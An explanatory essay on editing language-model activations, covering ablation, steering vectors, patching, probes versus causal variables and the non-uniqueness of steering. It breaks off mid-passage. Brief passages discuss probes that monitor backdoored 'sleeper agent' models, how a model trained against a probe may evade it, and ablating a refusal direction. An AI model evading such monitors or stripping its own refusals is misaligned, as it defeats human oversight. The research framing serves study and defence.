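# How much causal understanding is needed to edit a model's behaviour: ablation, steering and goal retargeting

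## Activations, directions and the edits made to them

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic steps, governed by numbers that are set by training rather than by a programmer. Developers usually change a network's behaviour by training it further or rewording the prompt. Researchers can now also edit the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a text. They look for a pattern in those numbers and delete, strengthen or overwrite it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2024 in which researchers strengthened a single internal feature of the model Claude 3 Sonnet and its answers drifted towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

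Someone may need to know very little about a network's internals to change them on purpose, just as a driver can steer a car without knowing how the wheel connects to the axle. But an edit can work on the test cases for the wrong reason, then fail or do damage on inputs that nobody tried. How much this matters may depend on the kind of edit, so this section describes the main kinds and the picture of a network they are all based on.

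### The vector that every layer adds to

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input. Activations change with every input, while the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

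Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this architecture that most later work on editing takes for granted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads from this vector, computes something, and adds its result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

h_mid = h_old + attention(h_old)

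h_new = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. The residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so an edit at one layer reaches all the layers after it. Later layers can also write back what an edit has removed. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream's whole vector space, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something by itself, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

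### Concepts as directions

A direction is a unit vector in activation space, and researchers often take it to represent a concept or behaviour. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts this way. If r is the direction for a concept and h is an activation, the dot product r·h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of r to h strengthens it. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

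It is still unclear how far the hypothesis holds. The strong form, that all features are directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has a great deal of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore propose limiting each claim to one feature, in one model, at one place in the network, on one set of data.

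An experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model that learned the board game Othello shows why such care is useful. Linear classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when they instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. The model had encoded the information linearly, but under a different description from the one the researchers tried first.

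*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the superposition hypothesis that a model encodes many more features than its activations have dimensions. If so, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and moving an activation along one direction also moves it slightly along others.

### Finding a direction by subtracting averages

The most common way to get a direction is difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of examples that have some property and a set that lack it, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token position. They then average the activations for each set, subtract the second average from the first, and divide the result by its length to get a unit vector.

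For example, suppose two-dimensional activations average (4, 5) when a property is present and (1, 1) when it is absent. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8).

Taking a difference in means is simpler than training a classifier, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains an advantage it has. Suppose a model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier, finds the boundary that best separates the labelled examples, so its direction tilts away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature. The unrelated feature drops out of a difference in means, provided that it varies independently of truth. On LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods classified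 statements about equally accurately, but the difference-in-means directions had more influence on the models' subsequent outputs. The best direction for reading a property can therefore differ from the best one for changing it.

The independence condition is hard to meet. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one axis, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the same axis in the opposite direction. A truth direction built from the first set alone would therefore be reversed for the second. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared a direction.

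### Reading, removing, adding, swapping

The simplest thing to do with an activation is to read it, which leaves the model unchanged. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction.

Directional ablation removes from an activation its component along one direction:

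h' = h − r(r·h)

For the direction r above and the activation h = (2, 1), the reading r·h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2r gives h' = (0.8, −0.6), whose reading along r is zero. The part of h at right angles to r is unchanged. In the procedure that *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes, researchers pick one direction from candidates from different layers and remove it at every token position and every layer, so later layers cannot restore it. The method is best known from work on a direction linked to chat models' refusals of harmful requests.

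Activation steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector v while the model runs:

h' = h + a v

With v = r and a = 3, the same activation moves to (3.8, 3.4), and its reading rises from 2 to 5. With a = 5, the edit would move the average example without the property, (1, 1), to the average example with it, (4, 5).

Although the two formulas look alike, ablation subtracts more when the reading is larger and nothing when it is zero, while steering adds the same vector to every activation, whether or not the concept was present. *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (2026) uses both edits on a language model that takes sound as input. Its ablation formula has an extra coefficient on the subtracted term: a value of 1 removes the "dog" component, and a value of 2 reverses it, which would turn the reading of 2 in the example above into −2. Its version of steering scales the added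 vector to the length of the activation. The study also edits along a "vehicle" direction and random directions. Without these controls, a change in the output might only be the result of disturbing the network, whatever the direction.

Zero may be a poor target for an edit. In the worked example, inputs without the property have an average reading of 1.4, so forcing the reading to zero pushes activations past where they would normally be when the property is absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises the same worry about a blunter procedure, also called ablation, in which researchers set a network component's whole output to zero, even though zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Common alternatives are to substitute the component's average output or its output on a different input.

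That last substitution is a case of activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with those from another to see what changes. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two solved examples followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and asked whether the statement was true. They then changed "Chicago" to "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and stored all the residual-stream activations from that second run. They reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one token position and one layer with its Toronto counterpart, letting the rest of the computation proceed, and measuring how far the odds shifted from FALSE to TRUE. In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations made a difference. One was at the city's name, and another already encoded the model's answer. The third was at the end of the statement and its full stop,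 and Marks and Tegmark interpreted it as holding the model's estimate of whether the statement was true.

Patching requires two well-matched inputs but no prior idea of which direction matters. It inserts values that the network itself produces, though in a combination that may never occur naturally. Researchers can also patch only the component along a direction r and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

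### Edits that last

An engineer can make all these edits while the model runs, without retraining it, and can vary an edit's strength, limit it to certain token positions or switch it off. Edits can also be written into the weights. Steering with a fixed vector adds a constant to a layer's output, so the constant can be stored with the layer's weights. Layers write to the residual stream through matrices, and an engineer can alter a matrix so that it no longer writes along a given direction. Edits to the weights affect every conversation, including those where the change is unwanted.

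Other weight edits target a single piece of knowledge, such as the answer to one factual question, and try not to affect related knowledge. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the computations inside networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge this harder than deleting knowledge, because the editor has to isolate the mechanism that holds the fact.

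Goal retargeting is the most ambitious edit because it would replace the goal that a trained system plans toward. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposed finding the internal process that searches for plans, finding the system's own concept of what its designers want, and making that concept the goal of the search.

### Causal precision

Suppose someone wants a model to flatter its users less. They average the model's activations over flattering answers and over plain ones, subtract one average from the other, and delete the resulting direction from the activations. The flattery goes down, so they have a control handle, which is an edit that reliably changes a behaviour, whether or not the model uses what they edited. If the flattering answers were also longer, the direction may carry length as well as flattery, and the edited model may become curt. That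 would be a side effect, a change in a behaviour other than the intended one. Some flattery may remain because the model also produces it through another mechanism. The edit may also work on the short prompts in the test set but fail in long conversations.

Ideally, an edit acts on the causal variable, the internal quantity that the model itself uses to produce the behaviour. Causal precision is how exactly an edit acts on the causal variable for the intended behaviour, and on nothing else, across the inputs where it will be used.

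An edit to one concept can change another simply because their directions overlap. Suppose a second concept lies along s = (1, 0) in the example above. The activation (2, 1) has a reading of 2 on that concept. Ablating r lowers the reading to 0.8, and steering raises it to 3.8, although neither edit was meant to change the second concept. The overlap between r and s is far larger than one would expect between two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, but a real model has many more concepts that an edit could disturb.

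Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) give the closest published measures in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They call an edit complete if it fully transforms the model's representation of the targeted property, and selective if it leaves the other properties alone. Their test case was grammar in BERT, an early and fairly small language model. In "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys", so an edit to the number of the subject should leave the number of the nearer noun unchanged. They measured completeness and selectivity with separate probes that played no part in making the edit. They trained these probes on data in which the numbers of the two nouns varied independently, so that a probe for one could not rely on the other.

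They combine the two scores, each between 0 and 1, by taking the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0, so its combined score is 0. An edit with a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0.5 scores about 0.67.

Every method tested gave up some of one virtue to gain the other, and none was reliable at all layers. Methods that only remove a property did far worse than methods that change its value, for example from singular to plural. This is a warning for directional ablation, because one of the removal methods, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out the direction it finds. However, the tests covered only BERT and a single point of grammar, which is a narrow base for general conclusions. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores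 to a larger chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and to the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its own method reached perfect completeness on most of the grammatical tests, but in one group an older technique better preserved the untargeted property.

Causal precision requires more than high completeness and selectivity scores. These scores measure an edit on one set of test sentences, but its users will also want to know how it affects later inputs. The scores also depend on what a probe can still read from the edited activation, and Lee and colleagues insist on distinguishing the claim that a property is readable from an activation from the claim that the model uses it to produce its output.

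## Why a readable signal need not be a cause

A classifier trained on a model's activations, known as a probe, can often detect a property that nothing later in the model depends on. Neuroscientists call a version of this problem "decoding from the retina", and *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) applies it to language models. A powerful enough classifier might identify objects from activity in the retina, but that would not mean the retina recognises objects. Likewise, if a probe can decode a property from a late layer, a sufficiently flexible probe could decode it from an earlier layer, because the model computes the late layer's activations from the earlier layer's.

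Barez and colleagues add that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. A very flexible probe can also learn to predict meaningless labels. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on random labels. If it is much more accurate on the real labels, that is good evidence that the information is in the activations, but the model may still not use it.

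### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not by itself answer questions at the next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the levels with a chat model's refusals of harmful requests.

Suppose researchers run a model on many prompts, record an activation h at some layer, and note whether the model refuses. If h helps predict refusal, meaning that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), then refusal is decodable from that layer. This association doesn't show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as the topic of the request, that affects both h and the refusal.

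In an intervention, researchers replace the activation h with a value h* they choose and let the rest of the computation run. Pearl writes this as do(h := h*), to distinguish setting a value from observing it. If p(refusal | do(h := h*)) differs from p(refusal), the edit changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested. This does not show that the model has no other refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply when it should refuse).

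A **counterfactual** question is about one particular run. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt? The answer does not extend to other inputs without further assumptions. Pearl's procedure is to infer the unrecorded factors behind the original outcome, make the change, and work out the new outcome with those factors held fixed.

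Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching carries out only the middle step, so most "counterfactual" claims about networks are really interventional. This seems too strict for a simple question about one activation. Without random sampling, a network gives the same output each time it runs on the same prompt, so an experimenter can rerun it with that activation changed. The objection is stronger for questions about a concept. To work out what the model would have done if it had not classified a request as harmful, an experimenter has to decide which activations would have been different.

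### From a correlation to an edit

Anyone planning an edit needs an answer at the second level, whereas a probe gives one at the first. The argument that the probe is not enough has two premises:

1. A correlation holds under the conditions in which someone observed it.
2. An edit changes those conditions.
3. Therefore, a correlation alone does not predict an edit's effect.

The first premise is hard to dispute, although the conditions under which a correlation holds can be broad. The truth direction reversed between two kinds of statement in one LLaMA-2 model but held for both in a larger one, so researchers have to check how far a correlation extends in each model.

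The second premise is true of almost any edit. Normally, earlier layers compute an activation, and its parts vary together. An edit sets one part and leaves the others unchanged. Some edits depart from normal conditions much more than others. Patched values at least come from a real input, while strong steering can produce an activation that no input would. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that steering edits typically lay almost entirely outside the space spanned by the differences between the activations they had observed. However, they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, so that space had at most ten dimensions. More prompts would have spanned a larger space and left less of each edit outside it.

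Guo and colleagues also prove that if activations never vary along some direction in the data, two networks can give identical outputs on all the data and still respond completely differently to a push along that direction. No correlation, probe weight or significance test computed from the data can distinguish the two networks, so none can determine even the sign of the edit's effect. In their simplest example, two coordinates are always equal in the data and the output copies the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly and implies that adding 1 to that coordinate will add 1 to the output, but doing so leaves the output unchanged.

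The word "alone" in the conclusion is important. If the two coordinates had sometimes varied separately, a regression of the output on both would have shown which one mattered. Researchers can also examine the network itself. One backward pass gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each activation and so predicts the effect of a small edit.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tests a measure that requires no edits or training. It applies the model's unembedding matrix, which normally turns the final activations into scores for the next token, to activations from a middle layer. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the measure already contains some causal information. Unlike a probe's weights, the unembedding matrix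 helps produce the model's output, as the last step of its computation.

### A probe that reads well and steers badly

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, which both average +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The noise in the two coordinates is independent, with variance 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The model's output equals the first coordinate.

The best linear probe gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its signal divided by its noise variance. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the probe points along (1, 4), or (0.24, 0.97) as a unit vector. Steering by one unit along this direction therefore moves the output by only 0.24.

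Ablation does little better. The average activation with the concept present is (1, 1), and its component along the probe direction is 1.21. Removing that component leaves (0.71, −0.18). The probe now reads zero, but 71 per cent of the output's mean signal remains.

The difference in means runs from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), giving the unit vector (0.71, 0.71). Steering one unit along it moves the output by 0.71, and ablating it removes the mean signal completely. Steering also moves the second coordinate by 0.71, which does no harm here because the output does not depend on that coordinate. In a real model, some other behaviour might depend on it.

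The table shows the results of adding each coordinate separately. The accuracies are calculated assuming that the noise is normally distributed and the concept is present half the time.

| Direction | Accuracy in reading the concept | Change in output per unit of steering | Mean signal left after ablation | Change in unused coordinate per unit of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe (1, 4) | 98.7% | 0.24 | 71% | 0.97 |
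| Second coordinate (0, 1) | 97.7% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Difference in means (1, 1) | 96.3% | 0.71 | 0% | 0.71 |
| First coordinate (1, 0) | 84.1% | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The one coordinate that the model uses is the worst of the four directions for reading the concept, because it is the noisiest.

Researchers who decode brain recordings have the same problem. *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations* warns that electrodes with small voltage changes can receive large classifier weights. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* points out that a feature can receive a large weight just because it helps cancel noise in other features. The usual correction, described in *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)*, is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the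 data, which recovers the pattern of differences between the classes. In the example, multiplying (1, 4) by the noise variances gives (1, 1), the difference in means.

The correction can't go further than that. Both coordinates carry the concept equally, so comparing activations with and without the concept can't show that the output ignores one coordinate. Finding this out requires looking at the output too, and the simplest test is to change each coordinate separately.

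### When a correlation is enough

A monitor only reads activations, so the second premise does not apply to it. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe uses the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and on the same prompts followed by "no". These examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the probe's AUROC was above 99 per cent, meaning it would rank a random triggered prompt above a random normal one more than 99 times in 100.

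According to the makers, triggered and normal activations lay so far apart that many directions would separate them. This makes monitoring easier, but it is also a reason not to treat the direction the monitor uses as the cause of the misbehaviour.

A monitor can still fail if conditions change on their own. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the second coordinate stops tracking the concept on new inputs and instead averages zero, with the same noise. The best probe's accuracy falls from 98.7 to 67 per cent, although the model behaves as before. A probe on the first coordinate, which is the causal one, stays at 84 per cent, so it is less accurate than the best probe in testing but more accurate after the change.

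*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a way to predict such failures for probes that detect truthful statements. The method measures the similarity between the probe directions from two domains, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. This similarity accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary angle between the probe directions. But the calculation requires data from the new domain, which may not be available when a monitor is first applied to unfamiliar inputs.

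Developers can also break the correlation by training a model to keep a probe's reading low, because the model may learn to misbehave in a way that the probe misses. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for deciding what to investigate, but not for judging whether a model is safe.

### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether models use the information that probes can read. They removed six grammatical or semantic properties, one at a time, from BERT's final representations and checked whether it got worse at predicting words. To remove a property, they repeated iterative nullspace projection until a linear classifier could do no better than guess the most common label.

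"Amnesic Probing" included two controls. One removed random directions, as many as had been removed to erase the property, because any large deletion might do damage. The other gave the correct value of the property back to the model and retrained the last step. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the damage.

Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy. Broad part-of-speech categories and the starts of phrases were both easy to decode, with probe accuracies of 92 and 85 per cent. Removing the part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy to 62 per cent, while removing as many random directions left it at 90. Removing information about where phrases start raised it slightly, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent, and the result for the ends of phrases was similar. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with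 the damage from removal, although six are too few to say much about the general relationship.

Those results are for text that included the word BERT had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. So BERT may use phrase boundaries to some extent.

The method works poorly for properties that take many directions to remove. Removing grammatical relations between words took out 738 of the 768 dimensions and cut accuracy to 7 per cent, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12 per cent. When the word was hidden, both removals lowered accuracy by the same amount, so by Elazar and colleagues' own standard that test gave no evidence that BERT uses the property.

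*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two newer, more precise removal methods. In two of three cases, random deletions hurt the model more than the original procedure did, which never happened with the newer methods. Barez and colleagues note that the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route, so even a perfect removal would leave some doubt about a null result.

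### Recent tests of probes as guides to editing

Guo and colleagues most directly compared the effect a probe implies an edit will have with the effect the edit has. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Researchers often pick features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then edit those features. In four language models, slightly changing a feature chosen this way typically had only 3 to 5 per cent of the effect that a linear probe implied.

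They trace this gap to several causes. A probe fits one slope across many prompts, but an edit's effect depends on how sensitive the model is around each prompt. The probe's signal may also vary with other coordinates, or with activations at other token positions, that the edit does not change in the same way. Ablation also removes more on some prompts than on others, and the model may be unusually sensitive on the prompts where it removes more.

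When ablating a feature changed the output, gradients correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for probes. The probes did worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. Their probes read only the last token, so they missed features that were active earlier in the text. For very large pushes, however, most of the gradient predictions were badly off.

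Choosing features by correlation can also miss useful ones. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. They propose describing such features by their effects on the output.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truthfulness probe into sparse-autoencoder features. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not the ones that most influenced behaviour. Features selected by both their alignment and how they activated changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as those selected by alignment alone. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that category relations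 could be linearly decoded from all four of its models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the decoded directions often had little control over word predictions.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests that a better probe might make a better edit. The study looked for a direction behind models' tendency to flip their answers. Ablating directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, while ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. The weakest direction had passed a test of statistical significance, so significance was not enough to guarantee a causal effect. But three directions from three models cannot establish a threshold. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found no relationship between probe quality and steering effect across four kinds of cue,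 though its probes were all fairly weak on the dataset used, so it could easily have missed one.

Weak probes also limit the conclusions that can be drawn from *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026). Its classifiers distinguished three kinds of medical error with about 51 per cent accuracy, against 35 per cent for a random control, and steering did not correct the errors. Another result is more informative: two methods of finding directions classified the errors equally well but gave different directions, so the researchers could not have chosen which to edit from accuracy alone.

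Evidence is also mixed on whether probes can identify the right layer to edit. In one setting with the speech model Whisper, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found essentially no correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering. Probing worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For speakers' ages in another speech model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an intermediate case. In Chameleon-7B, a probe was perfectly accurate at layer 5, where edits had their largest effect, but it was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, so it narrowed the search without identifying the layer.

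Probes therefore seem useful for choosing what to test, which is the role that Ivanova and colleagues gave them in 2021.

### How often claims go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also examined how researchers describe their findings, using 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models, published from 2021 to 2026. The language model Claude Opus 4.5, with a written codebook and some human oversight, rated each claim twice on Pearl's levels, once for the evidence that the method could provide and once for the wording. For evidence, probing counted as association, the first level, and patching and ablation counted as intervention, the second. For wording, the codebook placed "is decodable from" at the first level, "mediates" at the second and "encodes" at the third.

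The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5 per cent of the claims (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 44 to 63 per cent). Most of these claims were one level too high, often because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. About 12 per cent of all claims were two levels too high, typically because they used "encodes" for a probing result. The problem was as common in the rest of the papers as in their abstracts, so lack of space does not explain it.

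The exact figure depends heavily on how one reads a few words. Treating conventional phrases such as "the circuit" as harmless lowers it to 47 per cent. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as counterfactual in its codebook but associational in its checklist for other researchers. Under the checklist's reading, many of the two-level gaps would disappear.

Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. Depending on the model, they judged 34 to 66 per cent of the claims too strong.

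Their agreement on how confident to be was only 0.11, which is close to chance. In the original annotation, Claude Opus 4.5 was less confident about claims with larger gaps. These claims may have been harder to judge, but with such low agreement, the pattern may only reflect how that model rates its own confidence. Joshi and colleagues call the audit a pilot study and say it measures how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the underlying findings are reliable.

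## Controlling a behaviour versus finding the variable that produces it

A successful edit is better evidence than an accurate probe, because someone has changed the model and observed the result. But it can support claims of very different strength. An edit is sufficient for a behaviour if it produces the behaviour. The edited quantity is necessary if the behaviour does not occur without it. The edit is unique if no other edit would work as well.

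Suppose a model flatters its user whenever either of two internal quantities, a and b, rises above 1, and that on ordinary inputs only a ever does. Raising b to 2 makes the model flatter, so the edit is sufficient and b is a control handle. But a is the causal variable for the flattery that users normally see, so holding b at zero would not reduce it.

Removing a quantity tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. This test has the same limits as amnesic probing. A backup mechanism can hide a real cause, and general damage to the model can look like a specific effect.

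An edit that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, adding the difference in means raised the output, and ablating it removed the whole mean signal. The same was true of the first coordinate, the only one the model used. So two directions 45 degrees apart each passed the tests for sufficiency and necessity.

### Different vectors with the same effect

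Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are never unique. Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a table of the rates at which each of the model's output scores changes with each coordinate of the activation h. For a small edit,

output(h + a v) ≈ output(h) + a J v

Suppose the rest of the network ignores some vector v0, so that J v0 = 0. Then

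J(v + v0) = J v + J v0 = J v

and steering with v + v0 has the same first-order effect as steering with v. Any multiple of v0 would do as well, so there are infinitely many such vectors, and they can point in very different directions. If the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, then (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same effect, although they are 72 degrees apart. Someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which of them, if either, matches the model's own representation of a trait.

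The algebra is correct, but it applies only if v0 exists. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v0 would have to have no effect on any of them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked whether any direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small after layer 8 has no effect on any later component, and found none. A model could still respond very weakly to many directions, which would make steering vectors nearly interchangeable.

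To estimate how much of the space is inert, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations varied noticeably across 200 prompts, and found only 57 to 63 in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can vary around their average along at most 199 directions, so at least 95 per cent of the space would have looked inert in any model with that many dimensions. An edit can also have a large effect by pushing activations along a direction in which they never otherwise vary, as a worked example below shows.

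### Whether the steering vectors did anything

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector v. They then altered v by adding random unit vectors at right angles to it, one at a time. They used classifiers to compare the text each model wrote under v with the text it wrote under each altered vector.

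They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below the 0.2 cutoff that Venkatesh and Kurapath use for a negligible effect. They also compared v with a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. In this comparison, d stayed between about −0.25 and 0.25.

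These results would be strong evidence of non-uniqueness if the alterations were large and the vectors worked, but neither is clear. The random vectors had length 1, while v kept its natural length, and Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report that length. If v had length 10, adding a unit vector at right angles would turn it by less than six degrees, so similar behaviour would be expected.

They also say the vectors reliably shifted the traits and plot trait scores against steering strength, but they give no effect size for steering compared with no steering. If v raised formality by 1.5 standard deviations, a gap of 0.13 between v and its altered version would be small. If v raised it by only 0.1, the two edits would have similar effects mainly because both did almost nothing.

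The comparison with principal component analysis raises the same doubt. The method does not determine a vector's sign, so a vector and its negative are equally valid results. Under the linear approximation behind the null-space argument, if one makes the text more positive, the other makes it more negative. Close agreement in all ten cases is therefore easier to explain if the vectors had little effect, unless the researchers chose the signs to match.

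Two of the other results count against equivalence. In a test on different types of prompt, d between v and its altered version reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for those traits, but noise increases the standard deviation, which tends to lower d.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured the models' raw output scores after adding a random vector of the same length as v. This moved the scores 54 to 105 per cent as much as v had, so these random vectors were not in the null space. They emphasise that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further still. But replacing v with an unrelated vector of equal length is a larger change than adding that vector, by a factor of about √2. If the scores moved in proportion to the size of the change, adding the random vector would move them about 0.71 times as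 far as replacing v with it. The measured ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and somewhat lower, 0.47 to 0.68, for Llama.

The null-space argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a steering vector is unique, but the experiments don't show how different two effective vectors can be. A better test would use alterations of the same length as v and compare the resulting gap with the effect of v.

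### The subspace illusion

An inert component of a steering vector does no harm, since the rest of the network ignores it. Patching along a direction is different, because the direction determines both what the edit reads from the two activations and where it writes the difference:

h' = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

The edit can therefore read a value from a component that has no effect on the model's behaviour and write it somewhere that does. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it in a tiny network.

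The network turns a number x into the activation h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The signal passes through h3. The output does not depend on h1, so this coordinate is disconnected. The coordinate h2 is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the activation's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5. That component is 1/√2 for x = 1 and 5/√2 for x = 5, so the edit adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

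| Direction patched | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h3 alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along v gives the same output as patching h3, although v has no component along h3. The difference between the inputs comes from h1, and the effect on the output comes from h2.

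Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John is giving something to someone. The model completes such a sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, here "John", and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues still searched that MLP's activations with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it gives the desired output.

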